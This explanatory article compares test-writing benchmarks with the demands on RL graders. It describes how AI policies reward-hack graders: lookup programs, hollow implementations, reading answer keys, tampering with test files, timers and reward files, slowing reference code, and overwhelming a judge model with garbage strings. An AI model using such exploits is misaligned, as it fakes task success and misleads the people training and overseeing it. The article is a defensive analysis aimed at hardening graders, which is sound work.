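# Test-writing benchmark scores and how well graders resist exploitation in training

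## What does a grader do, and how is writing one different from writing tests?

In reinforcement learning for language models, a grader is the code or model that turns an attempt at a task into a reward, the number that training tries to increase. For programming tasks, the core of the grader is usually a test suite, a set of inputs and checks that a computer runs on a program. Several benchmarks now score AI models on how well they write test suites. A grader has to meet a higher standard in training than a test suite does on a benchmark, so a model with a high score may still write poor graders. The standard is higher because the model in training earns reward for anything the grader accepts, including wrong answers, and whatever earns reward becomes more common.

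### A sorting task with three tests

A coding task is an instruction for a program to satisfy, often with some existing code attached. A small example is to write a function that receives a list of whole numbers and returns them in ascending order. The reference solution is the program that the task's author treats as correct, and every valid test must accept it. In this example, it is a call to Python's built-in `sorted`. The test suite has three tests, which check that [3, 1, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3], [5, 5, 1] as [1, 5, 5], and the empty list as the empty list.

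To check whether the tests are good, the author collects four buggy programs, each with a mistake that a hurried programmer might make. Benchmarks do the same with a larger, fixed collection of buggy programs, called the wrong-solution pool.

| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5, 1] | [ ] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns the list unchanged | fail | fail | pass |
| Sorts in descending order | fail | fail | pass |
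| Drops repeated numbers | pass | fail | pass |
| Crashes on an empty list | pass | pass | fail |

The suite accepts the reference and rejects four buggy programs out of four. That is a static score, a measure taken on fixed solutions with nobody adapting to the tests, and it is a perfect one. Now consider a program that is not in the pool:

```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
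    if xs == [5, 5, 1]: return [1, 5, 5]
    return xs
```

The program passes all three tests without sorting anything. It stores the answers to two of them and returns any other list unchanged, which is correct for the empty list but wrong for [2, 1]. The score of four out of four is still accurate, but the pool contained no lookup program like this one, because people who are trying to sort a list don't write them.

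Automated search does find such things. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a real sorting case. MIT Lincoln Labs was evaluating GenProg, a tool that repairs buggy programs by evolving their code and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

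Builders of real tasks check their tests much as the sorting author did. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned recordings of people working at a command line into 1,530 tasks, and admitted a task only if its tests met three conditions. The reference solution had to pass every test, doing nothing had to fail every test, and incomplete versions of the reference, with steps removed, had to fail at least one. *FACET* (2026) describes a lighter check that uses two attempts, the untouched starting state and the reference. These checks catch many bad tests, but the three sorting tests would pass all of them and still accept the lookup program.

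Tests can pass a wrong response, such as the lookup program (an accepted error), or fail a correct one (a false rejection). If the sorting tests also imported a helper function called `merge`, they would fail every correct program that sorts some other way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the same kind of flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real Python projects. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so many valid fixes crash before any test runs. Of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, 59.4% had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI picked those problems because a model kept failing them, so the figure is a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. It also gives no evidence about accepted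 errors, because those are scored as successes.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both errors in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the 4.1% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review, so even careful reviewers can disagree widely about how much a set of tests lets through.

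### How training uses the grader

Both errors distort the score on a benchmark, but in training they change the model itself. Reinforcement learning from automated checks, which many papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), runs in a loop. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a distribution over responses, produces several answers to a task. The grader, which the same papers usually call a "verifier", marks each answer pass or fail. An update to the model's weights then makes answers like the passing ones more likely, and the loop repeats with the changed policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes grading answers to programming-contest problems by running the model's code against a set of predefined test cases.

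A common way to do the update is GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of the field. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

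In symbols, the answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes eight sorting programs and four pass. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each, so the update favours a passing program more strongly when fewer programs pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their scores don't differ and the policy learns nothing from the task, as Barber and Denain note in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI.

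Now suppose the only passing program is the lookup program. This could easily happen if the task description prints the three tests as worked examples, as programming exercises often do. The grader returns 1, and the lookup program gets the same +2.65. *Kevin* (2025) reports a similar problem in training models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The task came with a slow but correct version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and a small early model often called that version instead of writing a kernel. When the model could not produce a correct kernel, the answers that called PyTorch were probably the only ones with any reward, and GRPO's normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Switching to a stronger model helped, but that model still left the operations worth optimizing in PyTorch, so the researchers changed the grader to give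 zero to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put the underlying problem in one line of algebra. Write $p_G$ for the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ for the probability that it gives an accepted error. If the grader never rejects correct work, which they assume, the average reward is

$$p = p_G + p_H,$$

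and training raises the sum. Nothing in the objective depends on how the sum splits. Say a policy starts out writing correct sorting programs 20% of the time and lookup programs 1% of the time, and ends up at 10% and 30%. Its average reward has gone from 0.21 to 0.40 while its ability to sort has halved.

Reward that rises while correctness falls is the characteristic sign of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. The term doesn't imply a motive. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly judges cheating on evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. GenProg's empty list therefore counts as reward hacking, even though GenProg had no real understanding.

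How far a policy drifts towards errors the grader accepts depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or selection shifts the policy towards whatever the grader rewards. An author who samples one sorting program and runs the tests once applies almost none. Thousands of GRPO updates apply a lot, and so does sampling a thousand programs and keeping one that passes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term in the same sense and links more pressure to a higher chance that pursuing a stand-in for the true goal harms the true goal.

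### The parts of a grader that are not tests

So far the sorting grader has consisted of only three tests. A working grader has many more parts, and a policy's code may be able to reach each of them. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes a typical package for command-line tasks: an instruction, a recipe for building the environment, a reference solution that the agent never sees, and a folder of tests. A script runs the tests and writes a 1 or a 0 to a text file, and that file is the reward. The tests determine which digit is correct, but whether that digit ends up in the file depends on the other parts of the grader.

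The code usually runs in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system with the project's files inside. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built more than 32,000 containers from the histories of public software projects. For each one, they ran the project's full test suite before and after the human fix, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They then repeated the runs three times and threw out tasks whose results changed. These checks make the reward stable, but they show only whether the tests accept two programs, the broken one and the human fix.

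An agent can also exploit the files it has access to. A sorting agent that can read the test file can copy the inputs into its lookup table, and one that can edit the file can simply change the tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during early training runs, models retrieved bug fixes from a project's Git history (the stored record of its past and later versions) or copied the wanted function from a leftover build folder. The researchers deleted the leaks, and they isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the score. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the fitness function compared a program's output with target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the target files, and the function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

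When a grader rewards speed, its timer is part of the grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit in KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks that measures speed with an ordinary Python function. Submitted code can replace that function with one that always returns zero, and the grader then reports an infinite speedup. A repair would check that the timer is intact or move it into a separate process that the agent cannot modify. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of repair hardening. It has to stop the exploit while still letting legitimate solutions pass, and adding test inputs or expected outputs would not do that.

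The output parser, an easily forgotten part of a grader, turns the text that test tools print into pass or fail. Because log formats vary so much, Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model write a parser for each project from samples of its logs. If a careless parser for the sorting task only looked for lines containing the word "passed", a submission could print such lines itself.

Finally, a grader may include a judge model, a language model that scores answers against written criteria where no test can. DeepSeek's researchers didn't use learned reward models of this general kind for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That may well be true in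 comparison with learned judges, but it no longer looks accurate for test-based graders in general, given what the *Kevin* and *Maco-RL* researchers ran into.

NIST points out that agents make this harder because a model that can execute code has a very flexible way to act on its surroundings, and so has many more routes to an unintended solution. Barber and Denain collected interviews and written answers from 18 people who build training tasks, at AI labs and at the startups that supply them. These people consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

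### The argument in three steps

Writing tests means separating correct programs from the wrong ones that somebody has thought of or collected. A grader has to withhold reward from wrong work while a model in training is searching for ways to get it, and exploit resistance is how well the grader does this. The sorting example proves that a test suite can do the first job perfectly and fail at the second. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the lookup program was designed to pass the tests despite being wrong.

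1. Test-writing benchmarks score a test suite on fixed solutions, which do not change in response to the tests.
2. Reinforcement learning supplies a searcher that adapts: the policy produces new programs, and training shifts it towards whichever ones the grader accepts.
3. So a high score on such a benchmark need not mean a robust grader.

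## How do test-writing benchmarks compute their scores?

Every test-writing benchmark needs programs already known to be right or wrong. Benchmarks differ in where those programs come from, how many of them are wrong, and how they treat tests that reject correct code. Their percentages are therefore rarely comparable, and none is a general measure of how much wrong work a test suite accepts.

### One bug and its fix

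For each bug, *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a wrong-solution pool of one program, the code before the repair. The paper collected 1,983 bug reports from popular Python projects, each with that code and the human patch that fixed it. A model gets the bug report and the old code, and writes tests that should expose the bug.

Write $R$ for the old code, $X^*$ for the human patch and $R \circ X^*$ for the repaired code. A set of tests $T$ succeeds on a task if

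- at least one test in $T$ fails on $R$ and passes on $R \circ X^*$, and
- no test in $T$ fails on $R \circ X^*$.

The success rate is the share of tasks on which the model's tests succeed.

Suppose the old sorting function returns `sorted(set(xs))`, which drops repeated numbers because a Python set keeps one copy of each. The patch changes this to `sorted(xs)`. A test that checks whether [5, 5, 1] becomes [1, 5, 5] succeeds. So does a test that only checks whether the output has three numbers, even though it would accept a program that returns the list unchanged. Both tests get the same credit because the old function is the only wrong program the benchmark runs them on.

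SWT-Bench has a finer measure too, the coverage of changed lines. Let $r$ and $a$ be the numbers of executable lines that the patch removes and adds, and let $r_T$ and $a_T$ be how many of those lines the new tests run, over and above what the project's existing tests do. Then

$$\Delta C = \frac{r_T + a_T}{r + a}.$$

The sorting patch removes one line and adds one. Any test that calls the function runs both, so it scores 100% on coverage whether or not it checks the result. In practice, coverage and success are correlated. Tests from the best agent in the original experiments covered 69.4% of the changed lines on tasks where they succeeded, and 18.0% on the rest. But *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which extends the benchmark to more programming languages, confirms that running the changed code doesn't guarantee reproducing the bug.

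The best agent at that time, which ran on GPT-4, had a success rate of 18.5% on Lite, a 276-task subset. *ReProAgent* (2026) has since reported 58.43% on Lite and 70.30% on SWT-Bench Verified, a subset with 433 tasks according to *DPIAgent* (2026). LogicStar, a company that helped develop the benchmark, reports 84% for its own system, up from a previous best of 75.8%. The top result on the multilingual version is 57.94%, from Claude Sonnet 5.

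Microsoft's BC-Bench applies the same fail-then-pass rule to AL, the language of its Business Central software. The top entry on the *Test Generation* leaderboard, a custom agent running Claude Opus 4.6, has a mean score of 62.8%. The agent's pass^5 score, which by the usual convention is the share of tasks solved in all five runs, is 39.6%. The lower number probably also matters to anyone who needs thousands of test suites and can't inspect each one.

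Mündler and colleagues also tried generated tests on programs outside the pair. They had one agent write both fixes and tests for the same bugs, and kept only the fixes that passed the agent's tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter. If those tests had been used as a grader, over half of the rewards would still have gone to wrong fixes. The researchers didn't limit the experiment to tests that meet the benchmark's rule, so the result is only a rough guide to how a successful suite would do.

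### Coverage and mutation score

*TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) scores whole test files instead of tests for one bug. It uses 1,210 code files from 11 Python projects, each paired with its human-written test file, and has models write a new test file for each. One score, coverage, is the share of the code's lines that the passing tests run. Another, mutation score, is the share of synthetic bugs that the tests catch after a tool injects them into the code.

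High coverage is easy to get. The correct sorting function has a single line, and a test that calls it and ignores the answer covers 100% of it. If a mutation tool made that line return nothing, the test would still pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reviews research showing that coverage isn't strongly correlated with a suite's ability to find faults once suite size is held constant, whereas catching injected bugs does correlate with catching real ones. Jain and colleagues call mutation score "much harder to hack" for this reason. They mean that a test writer can't easily inflate the score, and their claim doesn't cover whether a policy can get past the tests.

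Mutation score requires tests that pass on the code under test, as *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) explains. If that code already contains a bug, this requirement excludes the tests that expose it. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that coverage and mutation score can help to compare models when the code is reasonably assumed correct, but are less reliable for finding existing bugs. Training tasks usually come with a trusted reference solution, so this problem is manageable. A bigger limitation is that a mutant is normally a small edit to correct code, and no small edit turns `return sorted(xs)` into the lookup program with its stored answers.

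In 2024 the best model on TestGenEval, GPT-4o, reached 35.2% coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. Only 7.5% of its test files passed in full on the correct code. A grader that used any of the other files and required every test to pass would have rejected that code. The passing tests in those files could still count toward coverage.

The way a benchmark scores test suites that fail to run can reverse its ranking of models. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a mean mutation score of 94.55% for DeepSeek Chat and 90.7% for GPT-5.2, counting only the suites that ran. DeepSeek's suites ran for 17.8% of the 100 classes and GPT-5.2's for 77.8%. If classes without a running suite counted as zero, DeepSeek would score about 17% and GPT-5.2 about 71%.

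*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, includes 90 test-writing tasks from real projects. Its mutant is the crudest of all, an empty stub that replaces the relevant code. The model's tests must pass on the working code and fail on the stubbed version. A language model also judges whether the tests cover all the cases on an expert's checklist. All the models in the comparison passed the stub check more often than the mandatory checklist items, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points.

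According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, *every* submitted test must fail once the relevant code is removed. A test that checks neighbouring behaviour would still pass, so it counts as extraneous and the whole submission fails. This rule is sensible for keeping a project's tests tidy, but someone writing a grader might well want that test, since a policy can break the neighbouring code while earning a reward.

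The top score here has also climbed quickly, from 44.36% for GPT-5.4 in the May 2026 paper to 67.04%, plus or minus about five points, for the current leader, Claude Fable 5.1. In July, Scale changed the dataset because some frontier models had begun looking up the projects' published fixes, so older and newer scores may not be strictly comparable.

### Pools of rejected contest programs

Programming contests are a large source of wrong programs. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) introduced TestCase-Eval in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* It has 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 200 rejected human submissions for each, or 100,000 submissions in all. The benchmark has two tasks.

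In the fault coverage task, a model reads the problem and writes $N$ test inputs without seeing any of the wrong programs. If $\mathcal{F}(t_i)$ is the set of wrong programs that input $t_i$ catches, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{total}}$ is the whole pool, the score is

$$\text{Cov@}N = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{F}(t_i)\right|}{|\mathcal{F}_{\text{total}}|}.$$

A wrong program counts once, no matter how many inputs catch it. In the fault exposure task, the model sees one wrong program and has to write a single input that makes it fail. The score is the share of programs that fail on the input written for them.

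Qwen3-32B, the best model in the 2025 experiments, scored 95.7% on Cov@20, close to the human experts' 97.2%. It scored 43.8% on fault exposure, while the experts scored 93.3%. The human figures come from two people and 20 problems, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise. With twenty tries, a model can catch nearly the whole pool of bugs without understanding any particular one.

Qwen3-32B's first input alone caught 50.8% of the wrong programs in the pool, so the pool must contain many easy bugs, which inflate scores. For example, if 95 of 100 wrong sorting programs crash on an empty list and the other five each fail in a different, subtle way, a suite with only an empty-list test scores 95%. If the pool keeps just one of the crashing programs along with the other five, the same suite scores 17%.

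### Counting independent error patterns

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built TC-Bench to remove this inflation. They started from contest problems whose official tests are available, and recorded which tests each wrong program fails. For each problem this gives a binary matrix $M$, with a row for every wrong program and a column for every official test:

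$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } i \text{ fails test } j,\\ 0 & \text{if program } i \text{ passes test } j. \end{cases}$$

A row is the program's failure signature. Their small example has three:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Row B is the sum of rows A and C, so only two rows are linearly independent and the matrix has rank 2. Luo and colleagues read the rank as the number of independent error patterns, and keep that many wrong programs for the problem. Any two of the three rows would do as a basis, so they prefer the pair with the least overlap. Their measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of tests that both programs fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. With $D_i$ for the set of tests that program $i$ fails,

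$$J(i,j) = \frac{|D_i \cap D_j|}{|D_i \cup D_j|}.$$

A and B both fail test 3, and between them they fail tests 2 and 3, so their similarity is 1/2. B and C also score 1/2. A and C share no failed tests and score 0, so the benchmark would keep A and C. On a real problem, finding the basis with the lowest average similarity is infeasible (NP-hard), so the algorithm starts from a random basis, swaps programs in and out as long as this lowers the average similarity, and repeats from many starting points.

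The rank is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to reject every wrong program. If a set of linearly independent columns is as large as the rank, every other column is a linear combination of the columns in the set. A program that passed all the tests in the set would therefore have a row of zeros, but every program in the matrix fails at least one test. In the example, tests 2 and 3 are enough to reject all three programs.

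Rank is better seen as a principled way to discard redundant programs than as a count of errors. Suppose one bug makes a program fail tests 1 and 2, and another makes a program fail tests 2 and 3. A program with both bugs will normally fail all three tests. The three programs' signatures, [1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1], are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 although there are only two bugs.

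Before choosing a basis, Luo and colleagues discard problems where a single official test rejects every wrong program, programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, and problems whose remaining matrix has rank below 5. The finished benchmark has 877 problems with 9,347 wrong programs, under 2% of the original submissions.

Its main score is the exclusion rate. With $Q$ for the set of problems and $W_q$ for the wrong programs kept for problem $q$,

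$$\text{exclusion rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{programs in } W_q \text{ that fail at least one valid test}}{|W_q|}.$$

A test is valid if eight correct programs all pass it. The paper calls the score "HackRate", using "hack" in the programming-contest sense of breaking someone else's program, not in the sense of reward hacking.

On a sample of 100 problems, one method of generating tests excluded close to 100% of the wrong programs in the unfiltered pool, but just over 50% of those selected for TC-Bench. Drawing 20 wrong programs at random didn't help, because the pool is full of trivial bugs and so is a random sample of it. Across the whole benchmark, the best combination of model and method in 2025 reached 62.96%.

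That winning entry, Claude 4 with a method called HT, had a validity rate of 71.56%. On an average problem, more than a quarter of its tests wrongly rejected a correct program, and the benchmark dropped those tests before computing the exclusion rate. A task author who has several correct programs can drop invalid tests the same way. An author without them would end up with a grader that fails correct work, and couldn't detect this from the exclusion rate.

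### The same tests on programs by different authors

A pool of only wrong programs can't be used to measure how many of the programs a suite accepts are correct. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *HardTestGen*. They built HardTests, a collection of 26,600 contest problems with machine-generated tests meant for use as training rewards. To check the tests, they sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models on 1,253 problems, and took ten human submissions per problem on 800. They used the contest sites' own verdicts or official tests to determine which programs were correct.

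Test-writing benchmarks compute precision and recall for each test suite. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, so a suite with low recall rejects many correct programs.

The HT-L suite contains only inputs that a language model wrote directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement. The full suite adds inputs from generator programs, which can produce large random cases. Some of these generators target flawed solutions that the language model first had to come up with. The results on the hardest problems, those at difficulty level 4 and above, were as follows:

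| Author of the programs | HT-L precision | HT-L recall | Full suite precision | Full suite recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.97% | 95% | 55.88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 17.12% | 98.59% | 59.68% | 93.93% |
| GPT-4o | 47.29% | 99.82% | 82.37% | 96.35% |
| Human contestants | 42.82% | 91.72% | 64.16% | 89.35% |

The first three rows use the same HT-L tests, but precision ranges from 8% to 47%. About eleven of every twelve programs from the 7B model that passed were wrong. This weakness is less visible on easy problems. At difficulty level 1, the same kind of test had a precision of 88% on the 7B model's programs and 99% on GPT-4o's.

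Precision also depends on how many programs are correct to begin with, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o's wrong programs are six times easier to catch. A suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of about 9% when 1% of a model's programs are correct, and about 51% when 10% are. That difference is as big as the one in the table, even though the suite is equally good at spotting wrong programs in both cases.

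Comparing two suites on the same programs gets around the problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are correct, $\rho$ the recall, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts. Then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{\rho}{f}.$$

Dividing the equation for one suite by the equation for the other removes $\pi$. The table then implies that HT-L's false-positive rate on the 7B model's programs is about 15 times that of the full suite. The ratio is about 7.5 for the 14B model, 5.4 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for the human contestants, who worked on a different set of problems. The 7B ratio is rough because that model probably wrote very few correct programs at this level. Still, the three models would have given the same ratio if false-positive rates depended only on the suites, so how much better one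 suite is than another also depends on who wrote the incorrect programs.

A plausible explanation from He et al. is that less skilled programmers write more programs that give right answers too slowly. Of the models' incorrect programs, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. For example, a naive program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root walks up from each node separately. This is fast on a random tree, because random trees are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. A short handwritten input will never expose the problem. TestCase-Eval's models also had trouble with slow programs. When given a specific program to break, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 52.2% of those with wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow.

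Liang and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of faulty programs that a suite detects and the share of valid programs that it rejects. These rates are easier to interpret than precision because neither depends on the balance between valid and faulty programs, though both still depend on which programs are in the pools.

### Nobody wrote the wrong programs to get past the tests

All these scoring rules share a limit that better statistics can't fix. They use solutions that were fixed in advance and weren't produced in response to the tests. The wrong program in an SWT-Bench task contains a bug that a developer introduced by accident. The contest programs came from people trying to solve the problem, and the three models in the HardTests experiment sampled their programs without getting any reward from the tests. Mutants aren't produced in response to the tests either. None of these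 programs was made to tamper with a test file or a timer.

In TestCase-Eval's fault exposure task, a model studies a program and tailors a test to it. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, where the model being trained adapts its programs to the tests.

TC-Bench's filters are sensible for a benchmark, but they could even make its pool less like the programs a grader has to check. Programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests typically pass the public examples and almost nothing else. A lookup program that had stored the answers to those examples would show the same pattern, so the filter would remove it as a trivial error. A suite that only reuses the public examples would accept that program, although any suite with fresh inputs would easily catch it.

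Liang and colleagues recommend freezing a test writer after adversarial training, then evaluating it on new tasks, independent pools of errors, and programs from other families of code models. This would catch a test writer that had only adapted to its training opponents. But the new pools would still predate the tests, so they could contain a program tailored to those tests only by coincidence.

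## What does a grader meet in training that a fixed pool leaves out?

A fixed pool leaves out three things that a grader faces in training: wrong answers that nobody thought to collect, actions that target the grader's environment instead of the problem, and repeated search guided by reward. A larger pool can include some of the missing answers, but it does little to cover actions on the environment and can't reproduce the search, because the programs in a pool never change.

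### Wrong answers that nobody collected

The lookup program from the sorting example is a wrong answer that the pool doesn't include. It doesn't interact with anything outside itself, so a benchmark could add it to a pool as easily as any other program.

Answers of this sort are common when a model looks for them. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass the graders of command-line tasks without solving the tasks as intended, and collected 3,632 runs in which a model succeeded. They labelled each run with one or more kinds of exploit. The most common label, on 2,243 runs (62%), was "hollow implementation", a solution that passes every test but contains no real logic. In 1,071 runs the model made up the expected output, and in 849 it followed the literal wording of the task but violated its intent.

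*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) gives some examples. One task was to write a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports on their health. An agent's script ignored the data and judged the disks by their names, which included `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`. Another task required a setting in a configuration file, and the grader only searched the file for the right text. An agent put the text in a comment, where it has no effect.

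A test author who foresees a shortcut can usually block it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, includes an example in a task about web-page layout. A program that gives every element the same display type would get that value right for most elements, so the grader credits an element only if all its layout values are correct.

The hard part is foreseeing the shortcuts. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the grader for *Gaia2*, their benchmark of assistant tasks in a simulated smartphone, on correct solutions they had altered in known ways, much as mutation testing alters programs. They point out that such checks catch only the behaviour their designers anticipated, and that the altered solutions may not resemble anything a real agent would do.

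### Actions on the grader's surroundings

The programs in a fixed pool do not change the benchmark's files, tools or clocks, but a policy in training may be able to change all of them. In 529 of the Terminal Wrench runs, a model read the grader's code or its answer key. In 428 it replaced or patched system tools or libraries, in 322 it tampered with shared state, and in 236 it manipulated timers, counters or scores.

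Adding test inputs doesn't stop most of the exploits that a fixed pool leaves out, because a submission that can make the grader report success will pass any number of them.

Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked early versions of their own graders and found several weaknesses of this type. One attack rewrote the reward file from a background process and passed the step. Another read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases. A third inflated the measured speed of a cryptographic function by storing the outputs for inputs that the grader reused. The grader measured a 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The stored outputs were correct, so a check on correctness alone would not have caught the attack.

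Timing exploits can also target the reference program. KernelBench computes speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. Zhong and colleagues describe a model that slowed the reference down instead of speeding up its own kernel, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

On some tasks it is hard to separate the answer from the grader's surroundings. One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Zeng and colleagues list three independent exploits for it: faking the software packages, faking the running process, and faking the tool that reports the resolutions. The agent needs permission to install packages and start processes to do the task, so the grader can't simply forbid changes to the machine and has to distinguish a real display from a fake one.

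### Search that responds to reward

Suppose a policy produces a particular exploit with probability $q$ each time it answers. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each answer has probability $q = 0.001$ of containing the exploit, the exploit will appear in a set of 49 answers about 5% of the time and in a set of 10,000 almost every time. A test on a modest number of answers can therefore easily miss an exploit that will appear during training.

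The number 49 comes from the KernelBench task where a model slowed the reference down. Zhong and colleagues also ran 49 attacks on that task by models that could not see the grader's code, and none of them used that exploit. Models that could read the code found it twice. The researchers note that finding the exploit did not strictly require the code, since a model could have worked it out from the idea of a speedup ratio.

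The formula also understates the problem, because answers in training aren't independent. As updates reinforce a rewarded exploit, the policy can start producing variations on it. A pool of programs sampled from the same policy before training would contain none of these variations.

This happened to the Gaia2 grader, which compares an agent's actions with a list of correct ones that a human annotator wrote. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the content of a message, it uses a judge model to check whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotator's.

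Froger and colleagues used an early version of this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the grader checked only the final message to the user, the policy learned to fill that message with strings that looked like code. The strings grew more complex as training went on. They contained no meaningful answer, but they overwhelmed the judge model, which accepted them. The researchers then added a check on the message's style that was the same for every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

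Search tasks were the weak spot, probably because nearly the whole reward depended on one judgement about free text. Most other Gaia2 tasks require several actions, some with details that have to match exactly, so fooling the judge model about one message wouldn't be enough.

Froger and colleagues also tested their grader on 450 hand-labelled runs and measured a precision of 0.99. This figure may not be for the early version that the policy exploited, so the case doesn't prove that a grader with a near-perfect static score can still have a serious exploit. But the labelled runs came from various models working on Gaia2 tasks, not from a policy that had learned during training what the grader would accept. Even if the researchers had tested the early version on those runs, they would probably not have discovered the exploit from its score.

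*Kevin* and *Maco-RL* also report noticing exploits during training and making repairs. Published cases are bound to favor exploits that somebody noticed, so they provide little evidence of how often a policy's exploits go unnoticed.

Besides wasting a training run, an unnoticed exploit may contribute to broader misalignment. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic link reward hacking in the company's production training to broader misaligned behaviour. Zeng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report for the finding that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment.

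### How common are exploitable graders?

Three papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, count exploitable tasks in the same five collections of terminal tasks. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The counts differ a good deal:

| | Bercovich and colleagues, April | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
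| Exploitable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| – from SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| – from the four Terminal-Bench collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Successful exploits recorded | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The June and October papers describe the same method. Each model got the task's instructions and a prompt to find shortcuts past the grader, but not the grader's code. A judge model then reviewed the 4,848 runs that passed and classed 75% of them as exploits, discarding the rest as legitimate solutions. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks flagged as exploitable and found no false alarms.

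The totals for tasks examined differ only because 1,968 counts 108 shared tasks twice and 1,860 counts them once. Terminal Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20. June's 323 exploitable tasks are about 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks, slightly more than the 16% in the paper.

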